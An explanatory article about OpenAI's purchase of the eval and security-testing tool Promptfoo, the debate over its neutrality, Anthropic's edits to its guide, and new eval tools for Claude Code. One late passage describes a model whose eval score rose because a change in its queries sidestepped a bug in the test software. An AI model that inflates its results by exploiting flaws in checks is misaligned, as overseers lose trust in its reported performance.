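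The companies didn't disclose the price, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Future AGI, which sells a competing product, puts it at $86 million. That is very close to Sacra's estimate of Promptfoo's value at its July 2025 funding round, so someone may have mistaken the old valuation for the sale price.

OpenAI promised to continue building the open-source project, and Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". D'Angelo, posting as dangelosaurus on the programmers' forum Hacker News, wrote that the code would stay public under the same license and that the team would keep supporting multiple providers, reviewing outside contributions and publishing releases.

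The promise about competitors' models came from Promptfoo's two founders, who were about to join OpenAI. OpenAI's own announcement contains no such promise, and nobody said how long any of the promises would last.

In both announcements, the sale was subject to the usual closing conditions, and neither company seems to have announced that it had closed. But by 17 April Promptfoo was describing itself on GitHub as part of OpenAI, so the deal had almost certainly closed by then.

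The promises held for at least the first few months. Promptfoo kept the MIT license, and work on the code continued. The repository had 8,187 commits on 17 April, and another user's copy from 11 August had 8,699, an increase of over four a day. Some of the new commits could be the other user's own changes, and some may be as small as a corrected spelling, but development clearly hadn't stopped. The latest release that DEV.co lists, from 16 June, was for the code scanner, not the eval tool.

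Promptfoo also continued to support Claude. At the end of May, it documented how to test Claude through Anthropic's API, through Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and through the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents. Promptfoo's *Agent rubric* describes a new kind of grader, an agent that can open and check the files another agent has produced. Either Claude or OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can act as the grader. In June, Promptfoo's *Eval Guides* included a tutorial on comparing skills written for Claude with skills written for Codex.

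Promptfoo's support for newer models is harder to check. An engineering school's June page on Promptfoo has a sample configuration file that names Claude Opus 4.7, a much later model than any in Anthropic's lessons. The sample suggests that Promptfoo accepted the model, but it doesn't show a successful run.

### The argument over neutrality

OpenAI now controls a tool that many developers use to compare its models with its competitors' models. One Hacker News commenter responded to the founders' plan to work "within the model and infrastructure layers" at OpenAI. The commenter wrote that if security testing became an invisible part of OpenAI's own service, teams building on Claude, Gemini or local models would lose their independent testing tool. D'Angelo hadn't replied to the comment in a copy of the thread from about two days later.

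Sacra argues in *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* that neutrality had been part of what Promptfoo was selling. The tool still works with many providers, but companies that use several models now have a reason to buy from a vendor that isn't owned by a model maker. Some competitors have an interest in encouraging worry about Promptfoo's ownership, and Future AGI lists its own independence as an advantage over Promptfoo.

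One reply is that the code is open. AI Productivity predicts that if Promptfoo began to favor OpenAI's products or closed its code, its users would quickly fork it and develop their own version. Open code is a strong answer to fears about the scoring code, because anyone can read the code behind `contains-all` and confirm that it treats replies from Claude and GPT the same way. A cautious team can also stay on a version it has already inspected instead of fetching the latest one each time.

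Another reply is that the tests run on the user's own machine. Starlog points out that the prompts still go to the provider being tested, but a team testing Claude doesn't have to share its prompts or results with OpenAI unless it uses an OpenAI model for grading.

Default graders are a separate problem. If a developer asks for a model-graded check without naming the grading model, Promptfoo uses a default, which OpenAI now controls. If that default were an OpenAI model, its grades would determine which outputs pass. Developers could identify the default by reading Promptfoo's code, but the code wouldn't show whether the model graded answers like its own too leniently. They can avoid this problem by naming a grader themselves, as Anthropic's lesson 8 does with Claude 3 Opus, but they have to know that the choice matters.

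Open code also doesn't stop OpenAI from deciding which features to build first and which providers get them. The evidence of favoritism so far is slight. Of the four agent graders in *Agent rubric*, two are versions of Codex, one is Anthropic's and none is Google's, but that could reflect what users had asked for. Any bias would more likely be a delay of a few weeks in supporting a competitor's new feature than rigged scores. Outsiders would find it hard to tell such a delay from an ordinary backlog.

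The threat of a fork is also weaker than it sounds, because the 23 people at Promptfoo who knew the code best were joining OpenAI. A fork would need its own maintainers to keep up with every provider's changes and to write new security tests as attackers find new methods. An old copy might be enough for years for a small team that only wants a few exact-match checks, but a bank that relies on current attack tests would have more to lose.

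### What Anthropic changed

At some point in the first months of 2026, Anthropic removed Promptfoo from its guide. The surviving copies give this order of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event or copy |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Anthropic publishes the guide |
| 9 March | OpenAI announces the purchase |
| 16 March | Stored paraphrase still includes Promptfoo |
| 9 April | Japanese translation has no Promptfoo and includes Arize |
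| 8 June | Official page has no Promptfoo and includes Arize |

The translation, Anthropic's *AI エージェントの eval を解きほぐす* (2026), shows that the removal happened by 9 April. The earliest possible date is less certain, because somebody could have written the paraphrase weeks before it was stored on 16 March. The removal most likely happened in the month after OpenAI's announcement, but the copies don't rule out an earlier change.

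The timing suggests a link between the purchase and the removal, and Anthropic had an obvious reason not to recommend a tool that a competitor was buying, but it doesn't seem to have explained the change. Anthropic also added Arize, which makes an open-source evaluation platform called Phoenix and a paid service called AX, so the removal could have been part of a wider update. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* later included advice from an Anthropic employee, which shows some contact between the companies but doesn't explain the edit.

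The removal also doesn't show that Anthropic's engineers stopped using Promptfoo. On 17 April, Promptfoo's GitHub page still named Anthropic as a user, although that could have been out of date. In the revised appendix, Anthropic doesn't say it uses any of the listed tools. It advises teams to choose a framework quickly and put their effort into the test cases, since a framework is only as good as its tests.

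The GitHub course probably still teaches Promptfoo. In a Chinese copy of lesson 5 from December 2025, before the sale, Anthropic has students set up Promptfoo to call Claude 3 Haiku. There is no sign that Anthropic has rewritten the lessons since. If the commands are unchanged, Anthropic's students now download the newest version of Promptfoo, which OpenAI maintains.

Anthropic's newer teaching focuses on agents. In a 45-minute workshop at Anthropic's 2026 developer conference, developers built an agent that makes slide decks, scored the decks with a test called SlidesBench and revised the prompt based on what failed (Anthropic, 2026). Lesson 1 teaches the same cycle, but an exact match can't grade slide decks. The workshop description doesn't mention Promptfoo.

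Anthropic's current documentation has its own example evals, including an exact-match test for sentiment analysis. There, Anthropic advises developers to prefer many automatically graded questions to fewer questions graded carefully by hand, even if each automatic result is slightly less informative. Developers can follow this advice with Promptfoo, another framework or a short script.

### OpenAI closes its own eval product

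OpenAI already had a product called Evals, which let developers create and run tests in its online dashboard or through its API. On 3 June 2026, less than three months after announcing the purchase, OpenAI (2026) said that it was winding Evals down and recommended Promptfoo instead. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled existing evals to become read-only on 31 October. In mid-November, OpenAI listed the product as read-only and due to shut down on 30 November.

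The two tools have similar parts, but OpenAI stored evals and their results on its own platform. Promptfoo's users keep their evals beside their application's code and can have them run automatically whenever the code changes.

To move an eval to Promptfoo, a developer has to write its prompts, model, test cases and grading rules into a new configuration file, then run it and check the results. OpenAI warns that scores based on the similarity of two texts may differ between the systems, and advises developers to validate a recreated model grader before relying on it. Old and new scores therefore may not be comparable, even if the application hasn't changed. In *Deprecation notice*, on OpenAI's forum, a user named cboisen asked about an export button that the migration guide had mentioned but that didn't seem to exist. The guide now describes a manual process that needs no export feature.

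OpenAI has sent its own customers to Promptfoo, so neglecting the tool would now hurt them too. That is a better reason to expect OpenAI to maintain it than a promise in an announcement. OpenAI might still give Claude or Gemini less attention than its own products, such as Codex, for which it already offers a Promptfoo plugin.

OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* explains how developers could also use Evals to test other companies' models. A model maker had therefore already offered a test for its competitors' products, but developers had not chosen Evals for its independence.

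### Anthropic's eval tools for Claude Code

By September 2026, Anthropic had released its own eval tools for Claude Code, its coding agent. One of them, the command `claude plugin eval`, tests plugins (packages that add instructions or tools to Claude Code). Anthropic's *Test plugins with evals* explains that the command runs a folder of test cases, each with a realistic request and one or more graders. A grader can search the reply for a pattern, check whether Claude used a particular tool, or have a second model judge the reply against a rubric.

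The command starts a fresh session for every run, with only the plugin under test loaded, and lets Claude work until it finishes or reaches a limit. It runs each case three times by default because, as Anthropic puts it, one run "tells you little". A run's score is the share of graders that passed, and a case's score is the average over its runs. By default, a case passes only with a perfect average, so every grader must pass in all three runs. This is as strict as the pass^3 measure in Anthropic's January guide.

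The command then repeats the runs without the plugin:

Δ = score with the plugin − score without it

If Claude scores 1.0 on a case both with and without a plugin, the plugin added nothing to the score on that case. Comparing the two is useful but doubles the number of agent runs. Ten cases with three runs each take 60 runs instead of 30, and model graders add further calls.

Developers can write the test cases themselves or have Claude propose them. If Claude proposes them, it asks what a good result looks like and suggests some requests that should trigger the plugin and some that shouldn't, a balance that lesson 8 lacked. The tool tests additions to Claude Code and isn't designed to compare Claude with competing models, so it doesn't replace Promptfoo.

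Anthropic also added two commands to a plugin for developers who build on its API. `build_eval` helps them create an eval and check its graders, and `hill-climb` helps them use that eval to improve an application. In *Claude’s new auto eval tool*, Hamel Husain (2026) described trying the commands with Isaac Flath on recorded conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. Husain is an expert on evals, but he is not a disinterested reviewer, because he sells a course on them and has published a competing set of instructions for coding agents.

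Husain's main complaint was that Claude suggested several possible failures and asked the two to choose one for an eval before they had read the conversations. They took its recommendation, the rules for transferring a call, without knowing whether transfers were a real problem. Claude then asked them to skim long conversations in a text file and report any wrong labels in a separate chat. Later it showed them only total counts and asked whether they would have scored any case differently, which they couldn't tell without seeing the cases. They eventually had Claude build a web page for reviewing the data.

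The resulting grader also combined four checks into a single pass or fail, so a developer couldn't see which rule the assistant had broken. Husain thought only one of the checks, whether the assistant had asked for confirmation exactly once, needed a language model. Code could handle the other three, such as whether the assistant had spoken during the transfer.

Husain was impressed by how well the tool found problems in the conversations, such as faults in formatting and in handing callers over to people. Husain rated it the strongest of the largely automatic approaches Husain had seen, and also agreed with much of Anthropic's written advice, including its emphasis on looking at the data.

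An example from Anthropic supports that emphasis. According to Arize's article, Buleandra, who works on Anthropic's Applied AI team, was about to report a large improvement in a newer model but read the transcripts first. The model had begun adding a limit to its database queries, which happened to avoid a fault in the test software. Arize reports that much of the improvement disappeared after Buleandra fixed the fault. A command that automatically revises an application to raise its eval score could produce the same kind of false gain if nobody reads the outputs.

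Husain decided not to use the tool for now. The review covers one session with one set of conversations. Some of its criticisms may soon be out of date, because the plugin's author told Husain an update would take the feedback into account.
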